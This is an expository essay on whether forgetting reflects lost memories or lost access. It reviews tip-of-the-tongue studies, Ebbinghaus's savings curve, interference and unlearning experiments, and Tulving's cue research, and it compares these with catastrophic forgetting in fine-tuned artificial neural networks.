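# Forgetting as Retrieval Failure: Lost Memories and Lost Access in Animals, People and Artificial Networks

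## Two ways to forget, and how to tell them apart

Forgetting is a drop in performance on something once learned, whatever the cause. People forget names, rats forget which way to turn in a maze, and artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, can lose abilities. In each case, either the stored information is gone, or it is still there but isn't retrieved.

The book chapter *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* opens with one of its authors boarding a plane and finding a famous actor sitting across the aisle. He could list several of the actor's films, and even the name of a character from one of them, but he could not recall the actor's name. The name, Robert Duvall, then came to him without anyone telling him, so it must have been in his memory all along. This was a *loss of access*, because he still had the information but could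 not retrieve it under the conditions at that moment. If the name had been gone from his memory and he had needed to learn it again, the failure would have been a *storage loss*.

Before the name came to him, he felt certain that he knew it, but that feeling did not prove that he did. According to the same chapter, people with a word "on the tip of the tongue" sometimes turn out not to know it. Recalling the word later is much better evidence that they knew it, and people usually do recall it. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that adults estimate they have about one such block a week, often over a proper name. In one diary study it covers, people eventually recalled 96% of the missing words. Kreuz and Roberts, in *What the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon Says About Cognitive Aging*, give a typical figure of over 90%, but add that people may be more likely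 to write down the blocks they resolved.

A missing word can also affect behavior before it comes back. Brown describes an experiment by Yaniv and Meyer in which people heard a definition, failed to produce the word, and then judged whether strings of letters were real words. If the missing word had been on the tip of their tongue, they recognized it faster than a comparison word. Having learned the word still affected them in some way, even though they could not say it.

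### Traces, cues and three accounts of forgetting

Learning leaves some lasting physical change in the brain, which researchers call the *memory trace* or *engram*. Nobody can yet read an engram directly. Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023), in *Engram neurons*, describe it as in many ways still hypothetical, something that must exist but that researchers are only beginning to understand. Experimenters instead observe performance on a test after a delay, called the *retention interval*.

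Performance depends on retrieval cues and context as well as the trace. A *retrieval cue* is anything present at the test that helps bring back the memory, such as the actor's face or the first letter of his name. *Context* means the background conditions during learning or testing, including the place, the time and the learner's internal state (drunk or sober, calm or afraid). In *State-Dependent Memory*, Radulovic, Lee and Ortony (2018) repeat an anecdote from the philosopher John Locke about a man who learned to dance in a room with a trunk in it, and afterwards could dance well only in that room or in another with a trunk in a similar place.

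Should a failure of that sort count as forgetting at all? Davis, Loftus and colleagues (2007), in *Forgetting*, disagree among themselves. One of the four, the psychologist John Wixted, wants to keep the word for cases where the cue has stayed the same. Write *P(t | q)* for the probability that a person retrieves an item at time *t* when given cue *q*. Forgetting has then occurred between an earlier time *t₁* and a later time *t₂* if

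*P(t₁ | q) > P(t₂ | q)*.

His example is a dinner at a restaurant called Maria's Cocina. The word "Maria" brings back "Cocina" the next day but not a month later. By this rule, failing to place an acquaintance who has changed from casual clothes into a uniform is a retrieval failure but not forgetting, because the cue is different. The rule also excludes things that a person never took in. Guskjolen and Cembrowski define forgetting more loosely, as the failure to express a memory that the animal could express earlier. Their definition leaves the cause open, so it suits a comparison of people, animals and networks better.

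Psychologists have explained forgetting in three main ways. In the *decay account*, memory traces weaken with time or disuse. A name learned ten years ago and never used since is hard to recall because little of its trace is left.

According to the *interference account*, people forget something because of other things they learned before or after it. This other learning can weaken the memory trace or compete with it at recall. One form of competition is cue overload, in which a cue becomes less effective at retrieving any one item as a person links more items to it.

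The *retrieval-failure account* holds that people and animals forget mostly because cues are missing or unsuitable at the time of the test. The memory trace may be intact, and a better cue would retrieve the memory.

Decay is a loss of stored information, retrieval failure is a loss of access to it, and interference could cause either. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), who tested people's recall of word lists, called stored information "available" and the part a person can retrieve "accessible". Koriat (2000) points out that this distinction is fairly recent. The older theory of learning, which was based mainly on animal research and explained behavior by links between stimuli and responses, did not separate storage from retrieval.

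### Why a failed test cannot decide

Decay and retrieval failure produce the same behavior. Suppose a rat learns to run to the left arm of a maze, spends a month in its cage, and then picks arms at random. Its memory trace may have decayed, or the trace may be intact but no longer brought out by the rat's surroundings or bodily state. Measuring the drop in its score more precisely does not show which happened.

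*Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* quotes an early writer on amnesia who considered two explanations for why patients had lost their memory of events before a brain injury. The injury might have erased the record, or the record might have remained but present events could no longer revive it. He wrote, "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses."

Evidence that forgetting grows with disuse also can't distinguish lost memories from lost access, even though the decay account predicts it. Barry, Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, showed 80 adults pictures of famous faces and places. The participants also reported how long ago they had last come across each name, on a five-step scale from a week to over two years. Each step up the scale raised the odds of a tip-of-the-tongue block, rather than successful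 recall, by about half. The participants said they knew the names they were blocked on, so disuse can apparently make a name harder to recall without erasing it.

Some researchers have tried to get around the problem by looking at the brain. In *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting*, Xu, Prat and colleagues (2025) had 33 students learn Swahili words for 12 minutes. They estimated how fast each student forgets by fitting a mathematical model to the speed and accuracy of the student's answers. Scans of the students' brains at rest predicted these estimates well (the correlation was 0.77). The predictive connections lay within the default mode network, a group of regions that includes the hippocampus and helps to maintain memories, and between that network and sensory areas. The team concluded in favor of storage loss, arguing that if forgetting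 were a failure of retrieval, the best predictors should have been connections with the frontal and parietal regions that control deliberate recall.

This evidence is rather indirect. The sample is small, and Xu and colleagues note that the default mode network may also help people retrieve memories. The model is built on the assumption that traces decay, so its estimate of the "speed of forgetting" is not independent evidence of decay. A more direct approach is to change the test conditions and see whether the memory comes back.

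### What a recovered memory shows

If a forgotten memory comes back, even in response to the same cue, something must have survived. In a study by Gruneberg and colleagues that Brown reviews, researchers contacted people some hours after a session, asked them again about words they had been unable to recall, and found that they could now produce 22% of them. Unless people had looked up or overheard those words since the session, the words had been in memory during the first attempt too. Clinicians use similar reasoning. According to *From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy*, Warrington and Shallice took variable performance in a patient as the mark of a problem with access. Damage to the knowledge itself should cause more consistent failure.

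If the memory does not come back, it may be gone, or the experimenter may not have found the right cue. Davis and colleagues disagree on a good deal, but they agree that this makes complete loss extremely hard to prove. Michael Davis argues that proof would require showing that every cellular and molecular change from the original learning had reversed, which nobody can currently do in any animal. David Rubin adds that the right cue may no longer exist. When a building comes down or a friend dies, memories that a visit or a conversation would have revived may never return, even if their traces are undamaged.

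A single successful retrieval can show that a memory was still stored, but repeated failures cannot strictly show that it was gone. This gives the retrieval-failure account an unfair advantage, because its defenders can always appeal to a cue that nobody has tried. Wixted advises psychologists not to spend much time on what finally happens to the trace.

That seems too pessimistic, because repeated failures to retrieve a memory are stronger evidence that it is gone than a single failure, especially when the tests are sensitive. One of the most sensitive tests measures *savings*, the reduction in the effort needed to relearn something compared with learning it the first time. A person who can neither recall nor recognize a poem may still relearn it faster than someone new to it would learn it. If many different cues fail, recognition fails and relearning takes as long as the original learning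 did, storage loss becomes the more likely explanation, though not a certain one. Physical evidence can also be strong. Davis accepts that a memory is gone when all the cells that stored it have died, as can happen in dementia.

Apparent recoveries also need careful interpretation. If a flight attendant had whispered "Robert Duvall" to the passenger, his correct answer a minute later would have shown only that he could learn a name. The same problem arises with a *reminder treatment*, in which an experimenter briefly exposes an animal to part of the original training situation before the test. The treatment has to be too weak to teach the task by itself, and the obvious check is to give it to untrained animals. *How the Brain Retrieves Forgotten Memories* (2004) calls telling real recovery from relearning a major challenge for experiments on amnesia.

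A treatment that teaches untrained animals nothing might still produce new learning in trained ones by building on a weakened trace. *The computational nature of memory modification* discusses rats that had learned a conditioned response and, just after retrieving the memory, received a drug in the hippocampus that blocks the production of new proteins. They responded less the next day, but after six days the response had returned. This looks like a temporary loss of access, but the drug could also have destroyed part of the trace, with later experience adding new learning to what remained. Recovery therefore shows that at least part of the memory survived.

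Miller and Matzel, in *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia*, trace the dispute over laboratory amnesia back at least 40 years. They think some of it comes from unclear definitions and the rest from real differences in theory.

### The same question in an artificial network

An artificial neural network turns one set of numbers into another. A network that labels photographs takes in the brightness of each pixel and produces a score for each possible label; the label with the highest score is its answer. It computes these scores using *layers* of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (such as replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, and everything the network learns is stored in them. The pattern of activity that a photograph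 produces inside the network is its *representation*, and the last layer, which turns a representation into an answer, is the *readout*.

Training usually starts from random weights, so the first answers are useless. The training program feeds in an example, measures the error *L* between the network's answer and the right one, and works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect that error. It then moves every weight *w* a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

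*w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w*

Here *∂L/∂w* is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Good performance comes from a very large number of these corrections.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained network further on new data. It adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the new data only, and nothing in the basic procedure protects the network's earlier abilities. Performance on the old material sometimes collapses, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

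A made-up example shows how such a collapse could be either sort of loss. Suppose the layer just before the readout has two units. A photograph of a cat produces activity of 0.9 in the left unit and 0.1 in the right, and a photograph of a dog produces 0.1 and 0.9. The readout computes the cat score as left minus right, and the dog score as right minus left. A cat photograph therefore scores 0.8 for "cat" and −0.8 for "dog". Now suppose that fine-tuning the network on birds alone raises the bird score to 2 for every photograph, so the network labels every cat a bird. The network has only lost access to the distinction between cats and dogs, because cats still produce 0.9 and 0.1, dogs still produce 0.1 and 0.9, and a new readout could easily separate them.

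Suppose instead that fine-tuning changes the earlier layers so that cats and dogs both produce 0.5 and 0.5. No readout can tell them apart, because it receives the same numbers for both. This layer has lost the distinction, although a layer nearer the input might still carry it.

In real networks the line is harder to draw. An ordinary computer keeps a document in one place and the program that opens it in another, so a technician can check whether the document still exists when the program fails. A network has no separate document. The same weights store what it has learned and compute the answer, and a change to them can damage the knowledge, the route to it, or both. (Brains may not be so different. Guskjolen and Cembrowski describe how neurons that were active during learning become active again during retrieval.)

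A photograph itself contains whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog, so finding that difference inside a network does not prove that the network learned it. Researchers often look for stored information with a *linear probe*, a simple new readout that they train on the network's representations while holding its weights fixed. But a successful probe may have learned the distinction during its own training.

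These checks are easier to run on artificial networks. A researcher can copy a network exactly, save it before and after fine-tuning, and test it with a thousand cues without changing its weights. The researcher can also give the same reminder or probe to a second network that never had the original training, to measure directly how much either one teaches by itself.

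## Decay and interference, 1885 to 1968

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, ran the first careful experiments on how forgetting progresses. He tested only himself, in 1879 and 1880, and published the results in *Memory* in 1885. A recall test was too crude for his purpose because a person either produces a memory or doesn't, so he measured savings, meaning how much faster he relearned material than he had first learned it. He noted that relearning a forgotten poem is also faster than learning a new one of the same length. Better memorizing skills alone can't explain this difference, because someone who had only become better at memorizing would learn both poems faster.

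He expressed savings as a percentage. If a person needs *L* trials to learn something and *R* trials to relearn it later, then

*savings = 100 × (L − R) / L*.

Someone who takes 20 trials to learn a list and 12 to relearn it has saved 8 of the 20 trials, a savings score of 40%. A score of 0 means relearning took as long as learning, and 100% means no relearning was needed. A person who cannot recall any items at the start of the second session can still score 40%, so the first experimental method for studying forgetting could detect memories that a recall test would miss.

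In his main experiment, Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables so that meaning wouldn't make some lists easier than others. He usually learned eight lists of 13 syllables in a sitting, repeating each until he could recite it twice without a mistake. After a delay of 20 minutes to 31 days, he relearned them to the same standard. He did this 163 times, for a total of more than 1,200 lists.

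In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment with Dros, aged 22, as the only subject. He spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists of Dutch-sounding syllables. The table compares his savings with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
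|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

The four people forgot in much the same way for the first few days. At 31 days Dros saved only 4%, while the others saved 20% or more. He had learned all his lists for that delay near the start of the experiment, when he was learning fastest, which made his relearning look slow by comparison. Correcting for this raises his score to about 14%, still below the others. Ebbinghaus's results therefore hold up well over a few days and less certainly over a month, at least in the few people who have repeated his experiment.

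Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed down. Ebbinghaus lost about a quarter of his remaining savings between 20 minutes and one hour, but only about a sixth between six days and 31 days. He summarized the curve with a formula, where *b* is the savings in percent, *t* is the time in minutes and the logarithm is to base 10:

*b = 184 / ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84)*.

The formula gives about 30% for one day, a little below what he measured, and 21% for 31 days, which matches. He offered it only as shorthand for his own results. If it is roughly right, some savings would remain for a very long time.

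The curve shows how much a person forgets but not why. Ebbinghaus described several rival theories. According to one, which he traced back to Aristotle, old traces survive unchanged underneath newer ones, and a lucky circumstance can bring an old memory back in full. According to another, memories crumble and lose their parts. He thought casual observation could not decide between them. His own experiment couldn't either, because it measured what happens to a memory under "the influence of time or the daily events of life which fill it". Psychologists argued for decades afterward over whether time or those events caused forgetting.

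### Time as a cause

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that disuse was enough to cause forgetting. His *law of disuse* of 1914, which MacLeod quotes in *Interference theory*, states that a connection between a situation and a response weakens if it is not exercised for a length of time. Most psychologists had long taken something like this decay account for granted.

John McGeoch attacked decay theory in 1932, calling it "logically meaningless" to treat time as a cause. Aging takes time, for example, but physical processes in the body cause it. He argued that psychologists should therefore look for what happens between learning and the test. McGeoch proposed that other activities during the interval interfere with the memory, and that the test situation may lack the stimulus that would bring it out. He also pointed to cases in which people recall something they could not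 recall earlier, which is hard to explain if traces only weaken. His point about missing stimuli anticipated the retrieval-failure account by decades, but interference got most of the attention.

McGeoch was right that time itself does not cause forgetting, but this does not refute a decay theory based on a process that takes time, such as the chemical breakdown of traces in the brain. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, notes that McGeoch also doubted this kind of decay but could not rule it out. According to the introduction to the essays by Davis and colleagues, most neurobiological theories of forgetting still assume some form of decay. Medina (2018), in *Neural, Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Active Forgetting*, reviews more recent evidence that the brains of flies and rodents actively erase memories.

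### Sleeping and waking

To separate the effect of time from the effect of new experiences, an experimenter would need someone whose brain keeps running while nothing new enters the mind. In 1924 Jenkins and Dallenbach tried to approximate this with sleep. Two students lived in their laboratory and learned lists of nonsense syllables. They then either slept or went about their day, and took a test after one, two, four or eight hours, according to the lecture notes *Theories of Forgetting*. They forgot far more slowly when they slept, whereas they would have forgotten equally fast either way if only the passage of time mattered. Jenkins and Dallenbach concluded that forgetting is mostly "the interference, inhibition, or obliteration of the old by the new".

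After this, psychologists largely abandoned decay, though the experiment did not really justify that. Decay predicts equal forgetting only if traces decay as fast in a sleeping brain as in a waking one, which nobody had shown. The students also forgot some syllables while they slept, which decay could explain. They learned at different times of day, too, late in the evening before sleeping and in the morning before staying awake. The paper's conclusion also leaves open what interference does to a memory, since "obliteration" would be a storage loss and "inhibition" might not be.

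Besides shielding memories from new experiences, sleep may help people recover memories they could not recall at first. Dumay, in *Sleep not just protects memories against forgetting*, re-analyzed two experiments in which people learned made-up words such as "frenzilk" and tried to recall them immediately and again about half a day later. The 36 people who slept in between still recalled 68% of the words they had recalled at first, compared with 46% for the 36 who stayed awake. They also recalled 17% of the words they had failed to recall at first, compared with 7% for those who stayed awake.

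Those recovered words seem to have been in memory all along, though people could not recall them at first. That isn't certain, because many participants encountered some of the words again in other memory tests right after the first attempt. But this happened in both groups, so it doesn't explain why the sleepers recovered more than twice as large a share.

### Interrupted consolidation

Wixted explains the benefit of sleep differently. He argues that a new memory trace is fragile and takes time to become stable, a process called *consolidation*. Forming other memories during that time, even dissimilar ones, uses up resources that the new trace needs. Sleep protects the trace because a sleeping person forms few new memories.

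The idea goes back to Müller and Pilzecker, who in 1900 had people study six pairs of syllables and then a second list, either 17 seconds or six minutes later. In a test an hour and a half after learning, the second list had harmed memory for the pairs only when the delay was 17 seconds. Perhaps the second list only stopped people from rehearsing the pairs. In 1925 Skaggs tried to prevent rehearsal by using practiced subjects who could keep their minds idle. He gave them algebra problems at different points in a six-minute delay. The problems generally did more harm when they came early, although not for every subject.

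Consolidation could also explain the shape of Ebbinghaus's curve. If traces decayed like a radioactive element, they would lose the same fraction every hour. Recall might fall, for example, from 80% to 40% after one hour and to 20% after two. Real forgetting slows down more than that, as it would if traces became sturdier with age. But Murre and Dros point out that averaging could also account for part of the curve's shape, because a list contains some syllables that the learner knows very well and others that he has only just learned.

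Wickelgren's 1977 review of the relevant experiments is evidence against Wixted's view, because he found almost no sign that new learning does more damage the sooner it comes. Wixted replies that most of those experiments had delays of days, did not control what people did in the meantime, and used new material that shared its cues with the old. Dumay's recovered words are also hard to explain, since on Wixted's account sleep can protect a trace but cannot make it easier to reach. If Wixted is right, much everyday forgetting is a storage loss caused by other mental activity.

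### Two lists with the same cues

Most research on interference concerned learning that resembled what came before or after it. In 1893 Bergström had people sort a deck of 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card, then sort it again with the piles in new places. The second sort took much longer, and people often made mistakes based on the old arrangement. When the second deck had different words or pictures, there was almost no slowdown, so tiredness was not the reason. Bergström concluded that he was seeing "the interference of still persisting associations", meaning that people still had the old habit and it was getting in the way of the new one.

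Later researchers mostly used lists of word pairs. A person first learns a list called A-B, with pairs such as *chair–dog*, so that the cue "chair" brings out the answer "dog". The person then learns a second list, A-C, which has the same cues but new answers, such as *chair–tree*. If the experimenter then tests the first list, people who learned both lists recall less of it than people who learned only that one. This is *retroactive interference*, in which later learning harms memory for earlier learning. If the experimenter tests the second list, people again do worse than those who learned only that list. This is *proactive interference*, in which earlier learning harms memory for later learning. (Computer scientists and psychologists later gave the same kind of lists to artificial neural networks.)

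Benton Underwood showed in 1957 how large proactive interference can be. He compared experiments in which people learned a list until they could recall it perfectly, then took a test a day later. They forgot only 20% of the list in some experiments and nearly 80% in others. Almost all of this variation depended on how many other lists they had learned beforehand. Ebbinghaus had memorized over a thousand, so he probably forgot much faster than someone who had learned only one.

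Underwood also argued that earlier learning causes most forgetting outside the laboratory, but this is much less certain. His view does not easily explain why sleep helps memory, since sleep cannot undo what a person learned years ago. Ekstrand tested the effect of sleep in 1967 by having people learn two lists and then spend eight hours asleep or awake. The sleepers remembered both lists better, even though a better memory for the first list should have caused more interference with the second. Underwood and Ekstrand also found no proactive interference when people had spread their practice on the earlier material over four days. In ordinary life people usually learn things over days or weeks, so interference from a crammed list may be a poor model of everyday forgetting.

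At least some of the items that people fail to recall because of proactive interference are still in memory. In 1972 Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle gave people four sets of three games to remember. The first three sets were outdoor games and the last was indoor games. People recalled the last set better if they were told about this difference, even if they were told only after studying the games. The hint came too late to affect what they had stored, so it must have helped them to retrieve it.

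### Unlearning and response competition

Interference between two lists could work in two ways. In *response competition*, both answers stay in memory. The cue "chair" is now linked to "tree" as well as "dog", and the stronger answer gets in the way of the weaker one, so failing to say "dog" is a loss of access. *Interference and Forgetting* explains forgetting in general this way, as trouble reaching one memory because others compete with it. In *unlearning*, learning *chair–tree* weakens or destroys the link between "chair" and "dog", which would be a storage loss.

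McGeoch's theory explained forgetting by competition. If competition were the only cause, more practice on the second list should make people give its answers by mistake more often when trying to recall the first. In 1940, Melton and Irwin found that extra practice did make people worse at recalling the first list, but that they gave fewer wrong answers from the second. Melton and Irwin called the additional cause of forgetting "Factor X" and proposed that it was unlearning. While someone is learning *chair–tree*, the first list's answer, "dog", still comes to mind, but it is now wrong. The link between "chair" and "dog" weakens because using it no longer brings any reward, much as a rat stops pressing a bar that no longer delivers food.

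The drop in wrong answers has another possible explanation. Someone who knows the second list very well may also be good at telling which list a word came from. When "tree" comes to mind, that person knows it belongs to the wrong list and says nothing. "Dog" could still be in memory but blocked by "tree".

In 1959, Barnes and Underwood tried to remove the competition by letting people give both answers, so they no longer had to choose between "tree" and "dog." People learned a first list perfectly and then practiced a second list 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. The experimenters then showed them each cue and asked for the answers from both lists. Even so, the more people had practiced the second list, the fewer answers they could give from the first.

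MacLeod considers this strong support for unlearning. It is better evidence than Melton and Irwin had, but it still shows only a failure to recall. Even when people are allowed to say both words, one may block the other from coming to mind. Barnes and Underwood themselves compared the effect to *extinction*, the process that makes the rat stop pressing the bar. They thought that people had become less inclined to give the old answers but had not truly forgotten them.

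Extinguished responses often come back after a rest, without any new training, which is called *spontaneous recovery*. If the answers from a first list come back in the same way, then learning the second list can't have erased them. Their return would also explain why proactive interference gets worse with time, since they would start to compete with the newer answers.

There was some evidence that first-list answers recover over time. In 1948 Underwood found that five hours after learning two lists, people recalled the second better than the first. After two days they had forgotten some of the second list but no more of the first, and they recalled both equally well. In 1954 Briggs gave people the cues and asked for whichever answer came to mind first. They gave fewer and fewer first-list answers while they were learning the second list, but more again later. This evidence is inconclusive,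 because the first-list answers might have come up more often only because the second-list answers had weakened.

Recognition tests also suggested that people retained more than they could recall. Heine reported in 1914 that later learning harmed people's recall of syllables but not their ability to recognize them. In 1947, however, Peixotto found retroactive interference in recognition. In 1966 Slamecka reported that people do not unlearn old associations when they learn new ones in the laboratory. Wixted counts this finding among the results that made the standard interference theory untenable.

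### Suppressing a whole list

In an experiment published in 1968, Postman, Stark and Fraser found that learning a second list made answers from the first list hard to recall, but that some of these answers later came back. Those answers must still have been in memory when people failed to produce them, so at least part of what looked like unlearning was a loss of access.

To explain this, Postman and his colleagues proposed that people suppress the whole set of first-list answers together. Suppose the first list contains *chair–dog* and *lamp–river*, and the second *chair–tree* and *lamp–coat*. To do well on the second list, a person has to stop saying "dog", "river" and every other old answer, and does so by favoring the new set of answers over the old set, without changing any single link. When the experimenter then asks for the first list again, the person can't switch back immediately,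 and all the old answers are hard to produce. The suppression fades with time until neither set has an advantage, and the link between "chair" and "dog" may have been intact throughout.

In ordinary response competition, by contrast, "tree" interferes with "dog" but has no effect on "river". Martin reported a finding in 1971 that fits suppression of the whole set better. When people tried to give both answers to a cue, recalling the newer answer made them neither more nor less likely to recall the older one. If "tree" were interfering with "dog", people who recalled "tree" should have been less likely to recall "dog". Suppression might also explain Heine's result, because a recognition test supplies the old items, so people don't have to produce them.

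Postman did not say how the suppression works, and other psychologists doubted that it was needed to explain forgetting. Anderson and Bower argued in 1972 that people tell the lists apart by the context in which they learned each one, and that this becomes harder as they encounter more contexts. Bilodeau and Schlosberg had already shown in 1951 that people recalled the first list better if they had learned the second in a different room.

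The recovery was also incomplete. The answers that did not return might still have been suppressed, or the second list might have erased them. In 1973 Postman and Underwood still saw no reason to give up the idea of unlearning, although by then Norman Spear was beginning to treat interference in animals as a problem of retrieval.

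## Experiments on people: stored words that are not recalled, 1966 to 1994

In the interference experiments, people sometimes recalled missing answers if the experimenter waited. Endel Tulving, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, found a way to prompt people to recall missing words without waiting. He and Zena Pearlstone treated two groups of people identically until the test, then gave one group better cues. Both groups had stored the same amount on average, so any difference in recall had to come from access.

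Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, analyzed results from 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each student heard one tape-recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped into categories of one, two or four words, with the category name before each group. One 12-word list included the weapons "bomb" and "cannon" and the crimes "treason" and "theft". The students knew that they had to remember the words but didn't have to remember the category names. Immediately afterwards, half the students in each class got a booklet of blank numbered lines. The other half got a booklet that listed the category names, with blank lines after each.

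Students who saw the category names recalled more words from every kind of list, although the difference was too small to be reliable for 12 words in three categories. The gap was widest for 48 words in 48 categories, where students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without. Students who had taken the first test without the names then took a second test with them, and nearly all of these groups improved. A second attempt by itself made no difference, since students who had the names both times averaged 21.17 words on the first test and 21.20 on the second.

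The category names might also have helped students to guess. A student who saw "weapons" could write "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of guessing from tables of the words that people think of when given a category name. They used the case of 24 words in six categories, where the names had given the smallest reliable benefit. Students with the names wrote down 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than students without them. If all the extra words had been guesses, they would have added about 0.16 correct words, but the actual difference was 1.7. The estimate may be too low, because a guess could match any of the four words in a category, but even four times 0.16 is well short of 1.7. On the longest list, a student who guessed in all 48 categories would have got three or four words right, but the names added almost 20.

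Tulving and Pearlstone also split each score into two parts:

*words recalled = categories recalled × words recalled per category*.

A category counted as recalled if the student produced at least one word from it. The category names increased the number of categories that students recalled, but not the number of words they recalled from each of those categories. In the lists with two or four words per category, students averaged 2.32 words from each category they recalled, with or without the names. So a student who had recalled no weapons could recall "bomb" and "cannon" after seeing the word "weapons", while a student who had already written "bomb" would usually gain nothing from seeing it.

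Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the missing words, though they did not claim all, were available in memory but not accessible without the right cue. Even with the names, students missed about 13 of the 48 words in the longest list, and decay or interference from other words could have erased those. Students were tested within minutes of learning the words, so the experiment shows that access can fail almost at once but provides little evidence about forgetting over weeks or years.

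The words a person can recall also vary from one attempt to the next. Koriat describes a 1967 experiment in which Tulving tested people three times in a row on the same list. Only about half of the words were recalled on all three tests.

### Cues and interference from later lists

In 1971 Tulving and Joseph Psotka used category names to study retroactive interference, the harm that later learning does to earlier memories. People learned between one and six lists, each with 24 words in six categories, and recalled each list right after learning it. At the end they tried to recall the words from all the lists. The more lists they had learned after a given list, the fewer of its words they recalled, as interference theory predicts. When Tulving and Psotka then gave them the category names, recall rose almost to its level just after learning, regardless of how many lists had followed.

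Most of the words that seemed lost to interference were therefore still in memory. Bäuml (1996) writes that earlier theories of retroactive interference emphasized storage loss, while modern ones attribute it mainly to retrieval failure.

The result does not completely rule out unlearning, however. Each category belonged to only one list, so "weapons" was a cue for a single set of words. In the older experiments with word pairs, people saw the shared cue "chair" at the test, and many still could not say "dog". Tulving and Psotka's experiment shows that learning more lists can make people fail to recall whole categories, but it does not test whether a new answer can erase an old answer to the same cue.

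### Encoding specificity

In 1973, Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed that a cue helps people recall something only if they stored the cue with it. They called this principle *encoding specificity*, where "encoding" means storing something in memory.

They had tested the idea in 1970 by showing people words alongside weakly related ones, such as "black" with "train". At the test, "train" helped people a great deal to recall "black". A word that had not appeared during study, such as "white", helped no more than having no cue, even though most people associate it much more strongly with "black".

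A simpler theory of how cues work was that a person who sees "weapons" thinks of various weapons and picks out the ones that seem familiar. If so, people should be able to recognize any word that they can recall, since recognizing it is the last step in recalling it. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they had gone through the list twice without a mistake. When they then saw the second word of each pair without its partner, they failed to recognize about 10% of these words, though they had just recalled all of them.

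The failures were much larger in the 1973 experiments. People studied pairs such as *glue–chair* and later wrote down the words that "table" brought to mind. They often wrote "chair", but they recognized only about a quarter of such words as ones they had studied. When they saw "glue" again, they recalled more than half of the words.

This makes a failed recognition test weaker evidence of storage loss. The learned word on its own is only another cue, and it can be a worse one than "glue", so people may fail to recognize a word that is still stored in memory.

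Critics can fairly say that the principle risks being circular. If a cue works, its defenders can say that the person stored it with the word, and if it fails, that the person did not. The experiments avoid this as long as the experimenter decides in advance which cues people see during study. (Spear argued along similar lines that animals need the cues and context of their training, and language models can also give a fact in answer to one wording of a question but not another.)

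### Cue overload

A cue that was present during learning can still fail if it leads to too many memories, a problem called cue overload. The response competition between "dog" and "tree" is a small example.

Tulving and Pearlstone's results look like an example, but they are weak evidence because students had less time to learn each word when the categories were larger. When each of the 48 words had its own category, students who had the category names recalled about 74% of the words. Students who learned 48 words in 12 categories recalled only about 65% of the words in the categories they remembered at all. The tape allowed three seconds for each category and one more for each word, so a word alone in its category got four seconds and a word that shared its category with three others got less than two.

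An overloaded cue makes a memory hard to recall but does not damage it, so a narrower cue should help. In the experiment by Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle, the hint about indoor games helped by separating the latest games from the earlier ones.

Wixted doubts that cue overload causes much forgetting outside the laboratory. He cites an experiment from 1960 in which Underwood and Postman had people learn either three-letter words, such as "age" and "end", or three-letter non-words, such as "ati". People already had many more associations with the words, and these should have interfered with their memory of the list over the next week. They forgot both kinds of list equally fast. Wixted concedes that the theory behind this prediction may have been wrong. But his other argument, that sleep protects memories even from unrelated mental activity, also suggests that shared cues do not explain all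 forgetting.

### Does everything stay in memory?

Good cues can bring back so much that people may never lose anything they have stored. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) describe this as the prevailing view in textbooks. PAR, a publisher of psychological tests, reports a survey by Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus in which 84% of psychologists and 69% of other people agreed that memories are permanent and that hypnosis or other special techniques could eventually recover details that people can't reach.

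The Loftuses argued against this view in 1980, in *On the permanence of stored information in the human brain*. They pointed out that recovering some memories does not show that all memories survive. Tulving and Pearlstone's students recalled about 20 extra words, but this does not show what happened to the 13 they still could not recall. The Loftuses also questioned whether many supposed recoveries were memories at all.

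The Loftuses' best-known target was Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who applied weak electric currents to the brains of awake patients. Some of them reported scenes that seemed to come from their past, and Penfield concluded that the brain keeps "a remarkable record of the stream of each individual's awareness or consciousness". *The Myth About Wilder Penfield's Brain Zapping* (2025), a blog post, reproduces parts of the Loftuses' reply. By Penfield's own count, only 40 of 1,132 patients had given reports that might have been recovered memories. Some of the 40 had heard only music or voices, and others had given reports too vague to classify. The few remaining lifelike reports seemed to the Loftuses more like reconstructions, made up of whatever the patient was thinking about just before and during the stimulation.

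The same post describes Penfield's patient T.S., who said during one stimulation that he felt as if he were in the bathroom at school. When Penfield stimulated a point nearby, T.S. mentioned a street corner, and when Penfield repeated the stimulation, T.S. recalled a song from a musical. If the current were replaying a recording stored at that point, repeating the stimulation should have produced the same scene.

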